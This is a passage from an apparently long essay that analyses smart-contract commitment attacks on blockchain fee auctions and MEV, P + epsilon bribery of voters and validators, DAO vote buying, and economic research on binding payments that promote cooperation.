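Landis and Schwartzbach claim that the condition almost always holds in large blocks if demand exceeds capacity by less than 53% and each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum. This can't be right. Suppose 150 users value a slot at $1, $2 and so on up to $150, and there are 100 slots. The highest losing value is $50. If the leader reserves k slots, the highest value left in the lottery is 150 − k, which gives a ratio of (150 − k)/50. The limit is also (150 − k)/50. However many slots the leader reserves, the keenest user in the lottery is exactly indifferent. Random values scatter around this tie, so with a fixed share of reserved slots the attack should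 work only about half the time. (A leader who sees the values first could choose k to suit them.)

The attack works much better if every user values a slot at well above zero. Adding $50 to each value in the example and reserving only the leader's slot gives a highest ratio of 1.99, compared with a limit of 2.98. The same problem does not affect Landis and Schwartzbach's similar claim for the Pareto distribution, in which a few values are very large but none is close to zero.

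Ethereum's fee mechanism, EIP-1559, adds a base fee to the auction. Every included transaction pays it, and the network destroys the money, so the miner receives only the tips. The base fee rises after crowded blocks and falls after blocks that are less than half full. Landis and Schwartzbach say that the attack works here too, but their condition subtracts the base fee B only from the higher of the two values. It should be subtracted from both, because the highest losing user would never tip more than w − B. The condition then becomes

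(v − B)/(w − B) < (n − k)/(n − m).

With this correction, a base fee makes the attack harder, not easier as in the published version. If the base fee is 5 in the three-user example, User 2 still gets 8 − 6 = 2 from the auction, but the lottery is now worth only half of 8 − 5, or 1.5, so User 2 refuses. The attack also needs more transactions than a full block can hold. Because the base fee adjusts to keep blocks half full on average, this should happen mainly during sudden surges in demand.

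In a later version of the work, *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) argued that the attack also works on second-price auctions, where winners pay the highest losing bid. It still works if some users are unaware of it, as long as there are fewer of them than slots. But users who dislike risk need better odds before they will give up a guaranteed slot.

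In this model, the miner loses almost everything but does nothing in response. A real miner could leave the contract out of the block or demand a minimum tip. The minimum tip would deter users in the same way as a base fee, except that the miner would keep the money. *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices* (2024) gives some theoretical support for fixed prices. With a single bidder, it identifies them as the only mechanisms that resist collusion and still give the bidder a reason to bid honestly, provided the price is not prohibitive.

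The assumption that everyone knows the others' values also matters, because users could otherwise misreport them. In an example from *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2024), a miner makes a private deal with users who value a slot at less than its posted price, which gives every user in the deal a reason to claim a value close to zero. The auction attack would instead tempt users to overstate their values, because those who claim high values might get a reserved slot.

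### MEV and the popsicle game

Whoever assembles a block also decides the order of its transactions. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from choosing or ordering transactions. The M originally stood for "miner", according to *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026). The definition in *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), a report by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, also includes validators and other agents.

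The sandwich attack is a common way to extract MEV. On Ethereum, pending transactions wait in a public pool, so an attacker who sees a large purchase coming can buy just before it, pushing up the price, and sell just after it. The victim's only protection is the maximum price they set. Mizrach and Yoshida (2025), in *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering*, counted more than one such attack for every two blocks. Sandwiching is somewhat wasteful for the attacker, who needs two extra transactions and loses part of the profit to other traders.

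In *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2024) asked whether smart contracts could let a block producer take more value. They model the producers of successive blocks as popsicle sellers along a boardwalk. The buyer stands in front of Seller 1 and values a popsicle at 1. If the buyer walks on to Seller 2, the gain from buying there is multiplied by d, which is less than 1 because the buyer loses value by waiting.

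Let d be 0.9. Without contracts, the most attractive offer Seller 2 can make is a free popsicle, which would be worth 0.9 to the buyer. Seller 1 can therefore charge 0.1, or 1 − d, and still make the sale. If extracting the money wastes a fifth of it, Seller 1 ends up with 0.08. (The theorem in the paper puts this profit at no more than α(1 − d), where α is the share wasted, but the paper's own payoff formula implies (1 − α)(1 − d).)

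Now everyone can deploy a contract, with Seller 1 going first, then Seller 2 and then the buyer. Seller 1 commits to the following rules:

- If Seller 2 commits to any price other than 1, charge 0.
- If Seller 2 commits to a price of 1, and the buyer commits to choosing Seller 1 and paying 1 directly, also charge 0.
- Otherwise, charge 1.

If Seller 2 offers a lower price, Seller 1 gives popsicles away, so the buyer has no reason to walk on. The same is true if Seller 2 charges 1. Seller 2 gets nothing either way, so it might as well comply and charge 1. The buyer then faces a price of 1 everywhere and might as well pay Seller 1 directly, which avoids the waste. Seller 1 gets the whole surplus of 1, and the buyer, who would have kept 0.9 without contracts, gets nothing.

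The threat against Seller 2 works much like the pledge in non-coercive extortion, since Seller 1 promises a third party something valuable if Seller 2 disobeys. If the threat fails, Seller 1 loses only the 0.08 it would have earned without it, so the threat is worth making unless Seller 2 is more than 92% likely to refuse. The outsider in the Concord example needed the chance of refusal to be below 40%.

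The attack's weakness is that Seller 2 and the buyer comply only because they lose nothing by complying. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that Seller 1 could charge slightly less than 1 and pay the other sellers a small amount for complying, or pay one of them chosen at random. But the buyer would gain 1 if Seller 2 refused, so the buyer would be willing to pay Seller 2 almost 1 to refuse. Seller 1 could offer Seller 2 at most 0.92 to comply, because if it paid more, it would do better by selling normally. The attack therefore works only if the buyer cannot make a binding offer before Seller 2 commits.

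The analogy is also imperfect because blockchain users can't pick a block the way a customer picks a popsicle stand, and block producers don't post prices. Landis and Schwartzbach assume that users can choose, reasoning that they set price limits and learn from experience which limits producers accept. Ethereum does meet one requirement of the model, that the sellers, here validators, know in advance who they will be. It announces them two epochs (64 slots) ahead, or about 13 minutes at one block every 12 seconds.

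### What public blockchains allow

These attacks require contracts that can respond to one another. Ethereum partly meets this requirement because its contracts' code and funds are public. Predicting what an arbitrary program will do is much harder than reading its code, but the auction attack only needs to recognise copies of one agreed contract. Even so, Landis and Schwartzbach believe that nobody could deploy the popsicle attack today, partly because most blockchains give contracts a limited set of instructions, but they worry about what future blockchains will allow.

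The models also assume a fixed order of commitment. A blockchain puts all its transactions in a single order, so everyone can agree afterwards on which contract came first, but this doesn't determine who gets to be first. *Rational Censorship Attack* (2025) examines contracts that recruit participants into a joint attack on a blockchain. Joining the first contract to appear is a natural way to coordinate, and an early contract with many members looks strong, so everyone wants to launch one as soon as possible. If rival contracts appear almost simultaneously and people choose between them at random, the chance that any of them succeeds falls.

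The parties who order transactions have an advantage in this race. According to Mizrach and Yoshida, two specialist firms known as builders now assemble nearly 80% of Ethereum's blocks. A builder who sees a profitable contract waiting could put its own version ahead of it. Submitting the contract privately offers only partial protection. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) cites a study of about 221,000 Ethereum blocks from January 2024, in which private transactions tended to get priority over public ones, especially when the builder received a payment. But the paper also documents sandwich attacks on private transactions. Rollups, which are cheaper networks built on top of a main blockchain, can work differently. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) explains that optimistic rollups, a common type, have no public pool of pending transactions, so rivals would normally see a contract only after it had taken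 effect.

The order in which players commit decides who wins. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025) studied players who commit without any fixed order. Each player chooses a rule for responding to the others' actions, and an outcome can occur only if it is consistent with everyone's rule. With two players, an outcome can be an equilibrium if and only if each gets at least as much as they could guarantee themselves whatever the other did. In the game with the coin, Alice can guarantee herself 0 by not using the weapon, and Bob can guarantee himself 0 by giving up the coin. An outcome where Bob keeps the coin and one where he gives it up both meet the condition, so the theory no longer predicts who ends up with it. With four or more players, any outcome can be an equilibrium, assuming that players prefer every outcome to a set of rules that no outcome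 satisfies. Gudmundsson and Hougaard emphasise the cooperative uses of such rules.

A contract also has to control whatever it promises. This is straightforward for money, and Gudmundsson and Hougaard sketch a system in which players lock up deposits and a coordinating contract carries out the investments that their rules imply. Bids for block space are harder to control. In the auction example where User 3 leads, User 2 could gain 4 by defecting and bidding slightly more, because this would make a 50% chance of a slot worth 8 certain. To deter this, the contract would have to hold a deposit of more than 4 that User 2 forfeits by defecting. The contract also needs block space, which might cost as much as the slot it is meant to secure. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest reusing one contract for many blocks or deploying it on a cheaper blockchain, though a contract on another blockchain would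 need reliable information about what happens on Ethereum.

Once a contract is on the blockchain, its owner cannot change it, although the community that runs the blockchain sometimes can. In 2016, attackers took more than four million ether, then worth about $60 million, from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. Ethereum's developers changed the blockchain's code to repair the damage, and the blockchain split in two. The community would probably not intervene like this to stop an extortioner with a small contract.

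The last assumption is that everyone reasons perfectly, which fast computers don't guarantee. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a reasonably quick method for solving games with two contracts in which players see every earlier move. But when some moves are hidden, solving a game with three players and a single contract is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. With an unlimited number of contracts, the problem is at least that hard even if nothing is hidden. These results concern the worst cases, and an attacker can copy a contract that someone else has worked out. The target may find it harder to work out the best response to an unfamiliar contract, and the attack fails if the target mistakenly refuses.

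Non-coercive extortion requires less from a blockchain than the auction and popsicle attacks do. It needs one contract that holds the reward and can check whether the target has paid and what the payee does, without reading anyone else's contract. Existing smart contracts can do this if the payment and the action take place on the same blockchain.

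## Bribes to validators and voters that may never have to be paid

A pledge on a blockchain can also be useful to someone who isn't seeking a fee. In January 2015, Andrew Miller devised an attack in which a briber offers to pay a whole electorate but pays nobody if the offer works. Buterin (2015), a co-founder of Ethereum, worked out the payoffs in *The P + epsilon Attack* and argued that Bitcoin mining has the same weakness.

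### The P + epsilon attack

Miller's target was SchellingCoin, a proposed system for recording facts about the outside world on a blockchain. Many people vote on whether a statement is true, and those who vote with the majority get a reward, P. Nobody checks the answer, but people are supposed to vote honestly because they expect everyone else to.

Suppose the statement is false and the reward is 10. A briber who wants the record to say "true" makes a binding promise: if the majority votes "false", everyone who voted "true" will get 11. If the majority votes "true", the briber pays nothing. A voter who is one of many then faces these payoffs:

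| | Vote "false" | Vote "true" |
|---|---|---|
| **Most others vote "false"** | 10 | 11 |
| **Most others vote "true"** | 0 | 10 |

The promise raises the payoff for a losing "true" vote from 0 to 11, so voting "true" is better whatever the others do. Everyone therefore votes "true", and the wrong answer wins. The voters collect their usual 10 from the system, and the briber owes nothing. The briber doesn't have to persuade anyone that the attack will succeed, because a voter who is sure it will fail expects to get 11 by joining it.

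The briber still needs to show that it could pay. With 1,001 voters, at most 500 can be in the minority, so the briber needs 5,500 to back its promise. The system could raise that sum by requiring deposits that voters lose if they vote with the minority, but a successful attack would still cost the briber nothing.

Voting "true" isn't quite a dominant strategy, though. DanielVarga (2015) linked to Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong, in a post titled *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, and one commenter objected that a dominant strategy ought to leave only one equilibrium. There is a second equilibrium, in which 501 people vote "false" and 500 vote "true". Anyone in the majority who switched would tip the result and still get 10. Anyone in the minority gets 11 and would get only 10 by switching. Nobody gains by switching alone, so the truthful answer, "false",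 wins and the briber pays 5,500.

That outcome requires each of the 501 to know that their vote is decisive. Buterin considered a looser version, in which each voter agrees to vote truthfully with, for example, 60% probability, so that the correct answer wins and some voters collect the bribe. It fails because a voter who probably won't tip the result does better by always voting "true", the bribed answer, and if all voters reason this way, the correct answer loses.

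Miners face a similar choice when a blockchain splits into two branches, since they are rewarded only for blocks on the branch that survives. In 2015, the reward was 25 bitcoins a block. An attacker could start a branch that reversed their own past payments and promise miners 25.01 bitcoins for each block they mined on it if it lost. Mining on the attacker's branch would then pay better whichever branch other miners chose.

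The P + epsilon attack and non-coercive extortion both use a pledge that costs nothing if it succeeds, but for different reasons. In the Concord example, Row pays the fee and Column never takes the action that would earn her the reward. In the P + epsilon attack, the condition for payment is never met because so many voters take the rewarded action. The voters pay no fee and lose nothing. The briber profits from the false record at the expense of the people who rely on it. The voting game also has two equilibria before the bribe, so it belongs to the class that Ramírez and colleagues left out of their theory.

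An extortioner could combine the two schemes by asking someone who would lose from a false record, such as a trader who had bet on the true answer, for a fee not to make the P + epsilon pledge. The extortioner in the Concord example lost 3 if Row refused, but here a refusal would cost the extortioner nothing as long as the voters responded as predicted. The threat would therefore be worth making even if the target was unlikely to pay.

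### Paying for the act, for success or for failure

Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, distinguished *guided* bribes, which reward an act whether or not the attack succeeds, from *effective* bribes, which are due only if it does. Miller's bribe is due only if the attack fails. In the voting example, a bribe of 11 has these effects:

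| When the briber pays for a "true" vote | What a small voter should do | Cost if "true" wins | Cost if "true" loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always** | Vote "true" | 11 per vote | 11 per vote |
| **Only if "true" wins** | Vote with the majority, as before | 11 per vote | 0 |
| **Only if "true" loses** | Vote "true" | 0 | 11 per vote |

The results of Karakostas and colleagues fit this pattern. They studied proof-of-stake blockchains, where validators who hold more tokens have more influence. In their model, the briber pays in dollars, and a successful attack lowers the token's price. With guided bribes, everyone taking the bribe is an equilibrium, but everyone following the rules is not. Some other equilibria exist in which a few validators take the bribe but the attack fails. With effective bribes, everyone following the rules and everyone taking the bribe are both equilibria, so the briber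 also has to convince validators that enough others will accept.

### From mining pools to Ethereum's validators

Most bribing contracts designed by researchers do pay when they succeed. *Smart Contracts Make Bitcoin Mining Pools Vulnerable* (Velner, Teutsch and Luu, 2017) describes an early one. Mining pools combine their members' computing power, and the contract pays members to withhold solutions from the pool's operator. In theory, an attacker with a single mining device could destroy all the big pools without losing money, if the pools' members care only about profit.

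*Smart Contracts and Bribes* (Bentham's Gaze, 2018) summarises three contracts that Patrick McCorry, Alexander Hicks and Sarah Meiklejohn designed for bribing miners. A contract can check the miners' work because a mined block is evidence of what its miner did. The first contract lets a briber control which transactions enter the blockchain. The bribed miners deliberately produce "uncles", valid blocks left out of the main chain. Ethereum paid a reward for uncles until it replaced mining with staking in 2022, and this reward covered part of the cost of the attack. The briber needs more mining power than the honest miners, and at least 25% of the total. The second contract pays for rewriting a blockchain's history, and the third pays miners in one currency for making another less useful.

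Judmayer, Stifter and colleagues extended such bribes across blockchains with Pay-To-Win, a method in which a contract on one blockchain pays for reversing, excluding or reordering transactions on another. A narrower attack targets pairs of people who trade often and keep a running balance off the blockchain, recording only the final result. If one of them records an outdated balance, the other can publish a transaction that punishes the cheat. The cheat could bribe miners to ignore that transaction, which earlier researchers had considered too expensive. In *Bribe & Fork*, Avarikioti, Kedzior and colleagues (2024) estimate that adding the threat of a split in the blockchain cuts the cost to about $125.

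#### Threatening voters with the loss of their reward

In each of Ethereum's 12-second slots, one validator proposes a block and a committee of other validators votes for the block they consider the latest. A committee member earns the full reward only if the next proposer includes their vote. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (Sarenche, Tas and colleagues, 2024) shows how the next proposer could exploit this by announcing that it will include only votes for the block before the new one. If fewer than 40% of the committee then vote for the new block, the next proposer can replace it and take its profitable transactions.

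A voter who complies gets the normal reward for this vote if the attack succeeds and nothing if it fails, while a voter who refuses gets nothing either way. Complying is therefore never worse, and the attacker pays nobody. To make the threat believable, the attacker can lock collateral in a contract that destroys it if the attacker breaks its word. The collateral would be worth more than the attacker would earn by including the other votes. Sarenche and colleagues estimate that replacing one block gains the attacker an average of 0.071 ETH, or about €170, which would raise its block reward by 56%.

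This is closer to coercion than to bribery. Its weakness is that refusal is also an equilibrium, because nobody loses by refusing if everyone expects the attack to fail. Sarenche and colleagues fix this weakness by having the attacker also threaten to ignore the same validators' votes in a later slot. A P + epsilon pledge would also work. Because a refuser already gets nothing, even a tiny payment to those who complied with a failed attack would make complying the better choice, and the attacker would owe it only if the attack failed.

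#### Buying votes, exits and randomness

Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, built and tested three contracts for bribing Ethereum's validators. Deploying each one would have cost less than $8 at July 2025 prices. They also compared earlier attacks and showed that none of the three 2018 designs compensates miners if the attack fails.

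The first of the new contracts, PayToAttest, buys votes for a rival branch. Validators sign their votes, and the contract releases the money when it receives the right signatures. A software upgrade in May 2025 made the scheme much cheaper to run, because validators voting for the same block now sign identical messages, and a contract can check thousands of combined signatures at once. The bribe only has to exceed the reward the validators would lose. In a short split, even validators who vote for the losing block keep about 74% of their maximum reward. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues put the total bribe for removing one block at less than 0.09 ETH, or about $334.

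The low price depends on how many validators are willing to sell. In the basic case, the briber is due to propose the two blocks that follow the one it wants to remove. Let s be the share of each committee that votes as the briber wants, including the briber's own validators. The honest voters support the targeted block in two slots, which gives it a weight of 2(1 − s). The briber's branch gets s from the second slot plus a temporary bonus of 0.4 for a punctual new block. The attack therefore needs

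0.4 + s ≥ 2(1 − s),

so s must be at least 53.3%. A briber with 20% of the stake would have to win over about 42% of all the other validators, within seconds.

PayToExit pays validators to leave, which increases the briber's share of those that remain. A validator collects by proving that it was registered and by providing a signed exit message. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues calculate that if Lido, the largest staking service, wanted to increase its share from 23.9% to about a third, it would have to offer 9.23 ETH to each departing validator. That is roughly the present value of nine years of staking income. They describe the sum as accessible to a motivated attacker, but 317,982 validators would have to leave, so the total would be about 2.9 million ETH, or $13 billion at the exchange rate they use. (They print the number of active validators as 123,611, which is fewer than would have to leave.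 Their other figures fit 1,123,611.)

To make this worthwhile, the briber would also need more than 250,000 ETH a year in profit from another source. The calculation assumes all profit-seeking validators are alike and ignores the queue for leaving. A validator could also take the money and rejoin from a new address, a loophole that Soóki-Tóth and colleagues acknowledge and leave open.

PayToBias lets the validator with the last of an epoch's 32 slots auction the choice of whether to publish or withhold its block. That choice changes the random number that determines who proposes blocks two epochs later, so others bid for the result they prefer. The contract checks the blocks' timestamps, since a gap of more than 12 seconds shows that the validator skipped its slot. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues don't estimate the bids. Withholding the block would cost the validator at least its ordinary income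 from that block.

On other blockchains, the effect of a bribe can depend on the protocol. *Competition, Collusion, and Corruption* (2026) tested an attack in which validators leave out a chosen victim's blocks. On the Bullshark protocol, one attacker with three bribed validators scored 66.3% on the measure of success, compared with 58.2% for four attackers acting together. The four did worse because the attack also damages the validators that carry it out, and damage to bribed validators doesn't count against the attacker. On Mysticeti, the same bribe made no difference because the attack already reached 76.1% without it. The bribed validators were assumed to comply in these tests.

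### Markets for votes

People already buy votes openly in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote with tokens on how to spend shared funds or change software. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) cites Votium, a marketplace where smart contracts carry out and verify the purchases. Software projects use another marketplace, Hidden Hand, to offer payments, called "bribes" on the site, for votes on how rewards are shared out. DefiLlama's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* describes LobbyFi, which collects voting rights from token holders and sells them for one proposal at a time, at a fixed price or by auction.

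The best-documented purchase took place in the DAO that governs Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. On 6 April 2025, a user called hitmonlee.eth paid LobbyFi 5 ETH, about $10,000, for the votes of 19.3 million tokens. The tokens were worth $6.5 million, according to blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025). The votes helped Joseph Schiarizzi win an oversight committee seat that paid about 66 ETH, including a possible bonus. According to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*, Schiarizzi said he had not asked for the votes and called vote buying "underpriced and risky".

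According to *DAO Discussion*, a debate on Arbitrum's forum, LobbyFi had said publicly that it was selling because it considered the election safe enough, since Arbitrum's foundation had already approved all the candidates. The sale was therefore an open transaction, not an attack on the voting system. It also involved no P + epsilon pledge, because the buyer paid for control of the votes.

The price of voting power in these organisations also depends on what the buyers want. Rossello, Balietti and colleagues (2026), in *Voters' preferences and the willingness to pay for voting rights*, found that people who oppose the status quo will pay significantly more for it. A briber may only need to bribe a few large holders if they dominate the vote, but *Voting-Bloc Entropy* points out that in a highly decentralised organisation a briber has to win over a large number of tokens.

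In hostile takeovers of DAOs, attackers have usually acquired tokens and voted with them instead of bribing other voters. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) cites a study of 28 real attacks, 10 of which relied on tokens bought on the open market. In the July 2024 attack on Compound, a lending service, the attackers gathered 563,790 tokens through exchanges and borrowed another 118,089, according to *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026). Their first two proposals failed. Fewer people voted against the third, probably because they expected it to fail too.

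Two reports from 2026 describe similar takeovers, although neither source is strong. NPinvestor's *BONK DAO mistede 20 mio. dollar i lovlig governance-manipulation*, a Danish article based on other coverage, reports that in early July someone spent about $4.4 million buying and borrowing tokens, then passed a proposal that transferred about $20 million from BONK DAO. Only seven accounts voted in favour, and turnout was 2.9%. In October, EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* reported a takeover in which about $1 million in collateral moved.

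These records contain no case of anyone demanding a fee by threatening to pay somebody a reward, no P + epsilon attack on a working system, and no real use of the contracts that Soóki-Tóth and colleagues built. People have paid for votes, but the bribes to Ethereum's validators remain published designs.

### Would validators take the money?

The estimates for Ethereum assume that profit-seeking validators will accept any bribe larger than the reward they give up. A bribe that small may not interest anyone. Spread over a committee of about 35,000 validators, $334 comes to roughly one cent each. An operator with a quarter of the committee would earn about $80 for helping to remove someone else's block. To earn this, it would have to install software that finds such offers and responds within seconds, and its identifying keys would be visible to everyone.

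The briber's profit also looks small. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues say the bribe is far below the typical MEV in a block, but Sarenche and colleagues estimate an average gain of 0.071 ETH, which is less than the bribe's upper limit of 0.09 ETH. If validators demanded even a few times the minimum bribe, the attack would be worthwhile only for unusually valuable blocks.

Validators' long-term stakes offer less protection than their size suggests. The coins staked on Ethereum were worth about $115 billion in 2025. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues argue that people wrongly treat this as the cost of any attack, when it applies only to a lasting takeover. Their $13 billion estimate for PayToExit is for changing who controls the stake. Removing a single block requires validators to cooperate for less than a minute, and none of the three attacks involves an offence for which Ethereum confiscates stake.

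A successful attack might still lower the price of every validator's coins. But a small validator can't prevent that by refusing, so it has little reason to give up the bribe. Large operators have more to lose and more influence over the result. Sarenche and colleagues found that enough voters acting together could defeat their attack on a series of blocks. They also designed a variant that, under mild assumptions about the attacker's share, staking pools of any size would have reason to join. Karakostas and colleagues found another problem with relying on the token's price to deter attacks. The more an attack lowers the price, the less it costs the briber to keep everyone bribed, because honest rewards and forfeited deposits are paid in the token and lose value relative to bribes in dollars.

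Most validators don't write their own software, but they install additions that pay. Over 90% run mev-boost, a program outside Ethereum's official rules that lets specialists assemble their blocks, and Sarenche and colleagues suggest that someone could extend it to deliver an attacker's instructions. The wide use of mev-boost shows that validators respond to money, but installing a widely accepted product is different from joining an attack, so it doesn't show that they would take bribes.

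The evidence that social punishment deters bribery is even weaker. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues accept that publicity may deter validators, but they expect that cryptographic proofs could conceal who took a bribe. A public controversy followed the sale in Arbitrum's case, but some delegates argued in *DAO Discussion* that the organisation could not realistically ban vote buying.

Buterin acknowledged that Bitcoin-style mining had survived despite the flaw he described. He suggested that there may be enough altruistic miners to make attackers unsure of success. This uncertainty matters a great deal because the attacker pays only if the attack fails. The lack of known attacks only modestly supports this explanation because, as Karakostas and colleagues note, bribery is hard to identify when payments happen off the blockchain.

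## The case that binding payments help cooperation

Most economists who have studied binding payments hoped they would help people cooperate. They usually start from Ronald Coase's 1960 argument about a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm. Suppose some extra cattle would earn the rancher $50 but destroy crops worth $80. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, he won't keep them. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer can offer him $60 not to keep them, which leaves both better off, so the crops survive under either rule. The general claim, known as the Coase theorem, is that people will agree on whatever arrangement is worth most to them in total if property rights are clear, everyone is fully informed and bargaining costs nothing.

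One payment is enough in this story because only the rancher's choice does harm. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players' choices do harm, so each has to pay the other.

### Paying each other to cooperate

In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) use an example in which two people can each contribute one unit to something they share. Contributing costs a person 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them, and a second unit is worth another 3 to each.

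| | Contribute | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Keep** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Keeping is dominant for both, so neither contributes and both get 0. Now suppose that, before they choose, each makes a binding promise to pay the other 2 for contributing:

| | Contribute | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| **Keep** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, contributing is now at least as good as keeping, and it is better by 1 if the other player keeps. It is an equilibrium for both players to contribute, and the two payments then cancel out.

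This is the compensation mechanism Hal Varian proposed in 1994. Each player can promise a reward only for the other's cooperation, and under that rule neither wants to change their offer. If Row offered less than 2, Column would keep, and Row would end up with 1 instead of 2. If he offered more, he would overpay. In general, an offer has to cover what the other player would gain by defecting from mutual cooperation (here 4 − 2 = 2), but it shouldn't exceed what the person making it would lose from that defection (here 2 + 1 = 3).

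The players already know what cooperation is worth to them, so they need only a way to make their promises binding. A regulator does not have to work out the right tax or subsidy.

### Experiments with paid cooperation

Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners’ Dilemma*, tested the mechanism on people. In their game, mutual cooperation paid the two players 6 and 7, and mutual defection paid 3 and 4. A lone defector got 9 or 11, depending on the player, and a lone cooperator got nothing. Offers of 3 to the first player and 4 to the second make both just indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Adding one unit to each offer makes cooperation dominant. The chance to make offers raised the cooperation rate from 26% to 50%. Andreoni and Varian found this encouraging, but they also saw signs that the players' tastes for cooperation and fairness affected the results.

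A larger experiment followed. Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, ran nine sessions at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with 16 people in each. They used three versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with two sessions for each version in which players could offer payments and one in which they couldn't. Everyone played 25 rounds and changed partners at random within a group of four. The cooperation rates were:

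| | Without offers | With offers |
|---|---|---|
| **Game 1** | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| **Game 2** | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| **Game 3** | 10.8% | 42.9% |

These games were harder than Andreoni and Varian's because reasonable offers still left two equilibria. In Game 1, mutual cooperation paid 40 and 52, and mutual defection paid 28 and 24. If the first player offered 12 and the second offered 16, mutual cooperation paid 44 and 48. But a player who expected the other to defect still did better by defecting too.

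Cooperation was least common when the offers were too small to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. It was 10 to 25 percentage points more common when they were just large enough, and another 18 to 38 points more common when they left some margin. Equal offers also helped. In Game 1, when both players made the same offer and it left some margin, both cooperated in 16 of 17 cases.

The evidence that payments increase cooperation is therefore good, but payments don't guarantee it. In Game 3, even when offers were consistent with cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium, both players cooperated only 29% of the time. Charness and colleagues also recruited students with high grades or a background in mathematics or science, who may have understood the incentives better than most people would. More importantly for the dispute about extortion, players could promise a reward only for cooperation,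 so nobody could offer money for a harmful action or demand a fee for not making such an offer.

### Promises that an outsider never has to keep

An outsider can make the promises instead of the players. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, consider someone who can't change the rules of a game, forbid any action or charge the players, but whose promises everyone trusts. In their example, two users each choose between a fast and a slow internet provider, and sharing a provider halves its speed:

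| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The outsider wants them to use different providers. It promises a payment of 10 to User 1, who chooses the row, if both choose Fast, and a payment of 10 to User 2 if both choose Slow. If User 2 chooses Fast, User 1 now gets 13 from Fast and 4 from Slow. If User 2 chooses Slow, User 1 gets 6 from Fast and 2 from Slow. Fast is therefore dominant for User 1, and Slow is dominant for User 2 by the same reasoning. They use different providers, and the outsider pays nothing.

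An outsider can use promised rewards to get players to play any pure Nash equilibrium of a finite game. The outsider promises each player a large reward for playing their part in the equilibrium if anyone else departs from it. If nobody else departs, the player needs no reward, because in an equilibrium they already have nothing better to do. Playing their part is therefore dominant for every player, so everyone does it and the outsider never has to pay. Monderer and Tennenholtz call an action dominant over another if it is never worse and sometimes better.

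Other outcomes cost money. If z is the outcome that the outsider wants, the price is

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z)],

where uᵢ is player i's payoff and z₋ᵢ stands for the others' actions in z. Each term is the most that one player could gain by departing from z alone, and an outcome is free exactly when nobody could gain anything, which makes it an equilibrium.

The same formula gives the price of the extortioner's threat. In the Concord example, the extortioner threatens to move play to Bottom and Left. Row couldn't gain by deviating alone from that outcome, but Column could gain 2, so the price is 2, which is the amount the pledge had to exceed. Since Concord has only one equilibrium and the extortioner has to threaten a different outcome, a refusal always costs the extortioner something.

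In a game with two equilibria, the threat can cost the outsider nothing. In the provider example, the outsider could offer to reverse its promises for a fee of 1, so that User 2 got the fast provider, and otherwise leave them as they were. User 2 gets 5 by paying and 4 by refusing, and the outsider loses nothing either way. The P + epsilon attack is cheap for a similar reason. Everyone voting for the false answer was already an equilibrium before the bribe.

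Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the well-meaning outsider can see what everyone did, and they show that free implementation is generally impossible if the players have private information about their own payoffs. With an extra tool called an implementation device, the outsider can also bring about any equilibrium in which players choose at random, again at no cost and without seeing how they randomise. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that each player avoids actions that are never better and sometimes worse than another action.

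### When both players can promise anything

Varian's mechanism works partly because it restricts what players can promise. Jackson and Wilkie remove this restriction by letting players simultaneously announce binding payments to each other that can depend on both players' actions. A player can even promise to pay the other if they themselves take a certain action, which amounts to a self-imposed fine.

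In the contribution game, this gives Row something better to do than offer 2. Suppose Column still promises to pay him 2 if he contributes, but he promises to pay her 1.1 for each unit that *either* of them contributes:

| | Contribute | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Keep** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Row's promise cancels more than half of the reward Column offered him, so keeping is again Row's dominant strategy. Column sees this and contributes, because he then gets 0.1 instead of nothing. Row gets 2.9 instead of 2, and their combined payoff falls from 4 to 3.

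Column has the same opportunity. Jackson and Wilkie define a player's *solo payoff* as the most that player could secure if nobody else could make promises. Here it is 3 for each player, because either could pay the other just over 1 to contribute and then contribute nothing. With two players, any equilibrium in which neither promises nor actions are random must give each player at least their solo payoff. That would require a total of 6, but the most they can produce together is 4. The only equilibria involve randomly chosen promises and are inefficient.

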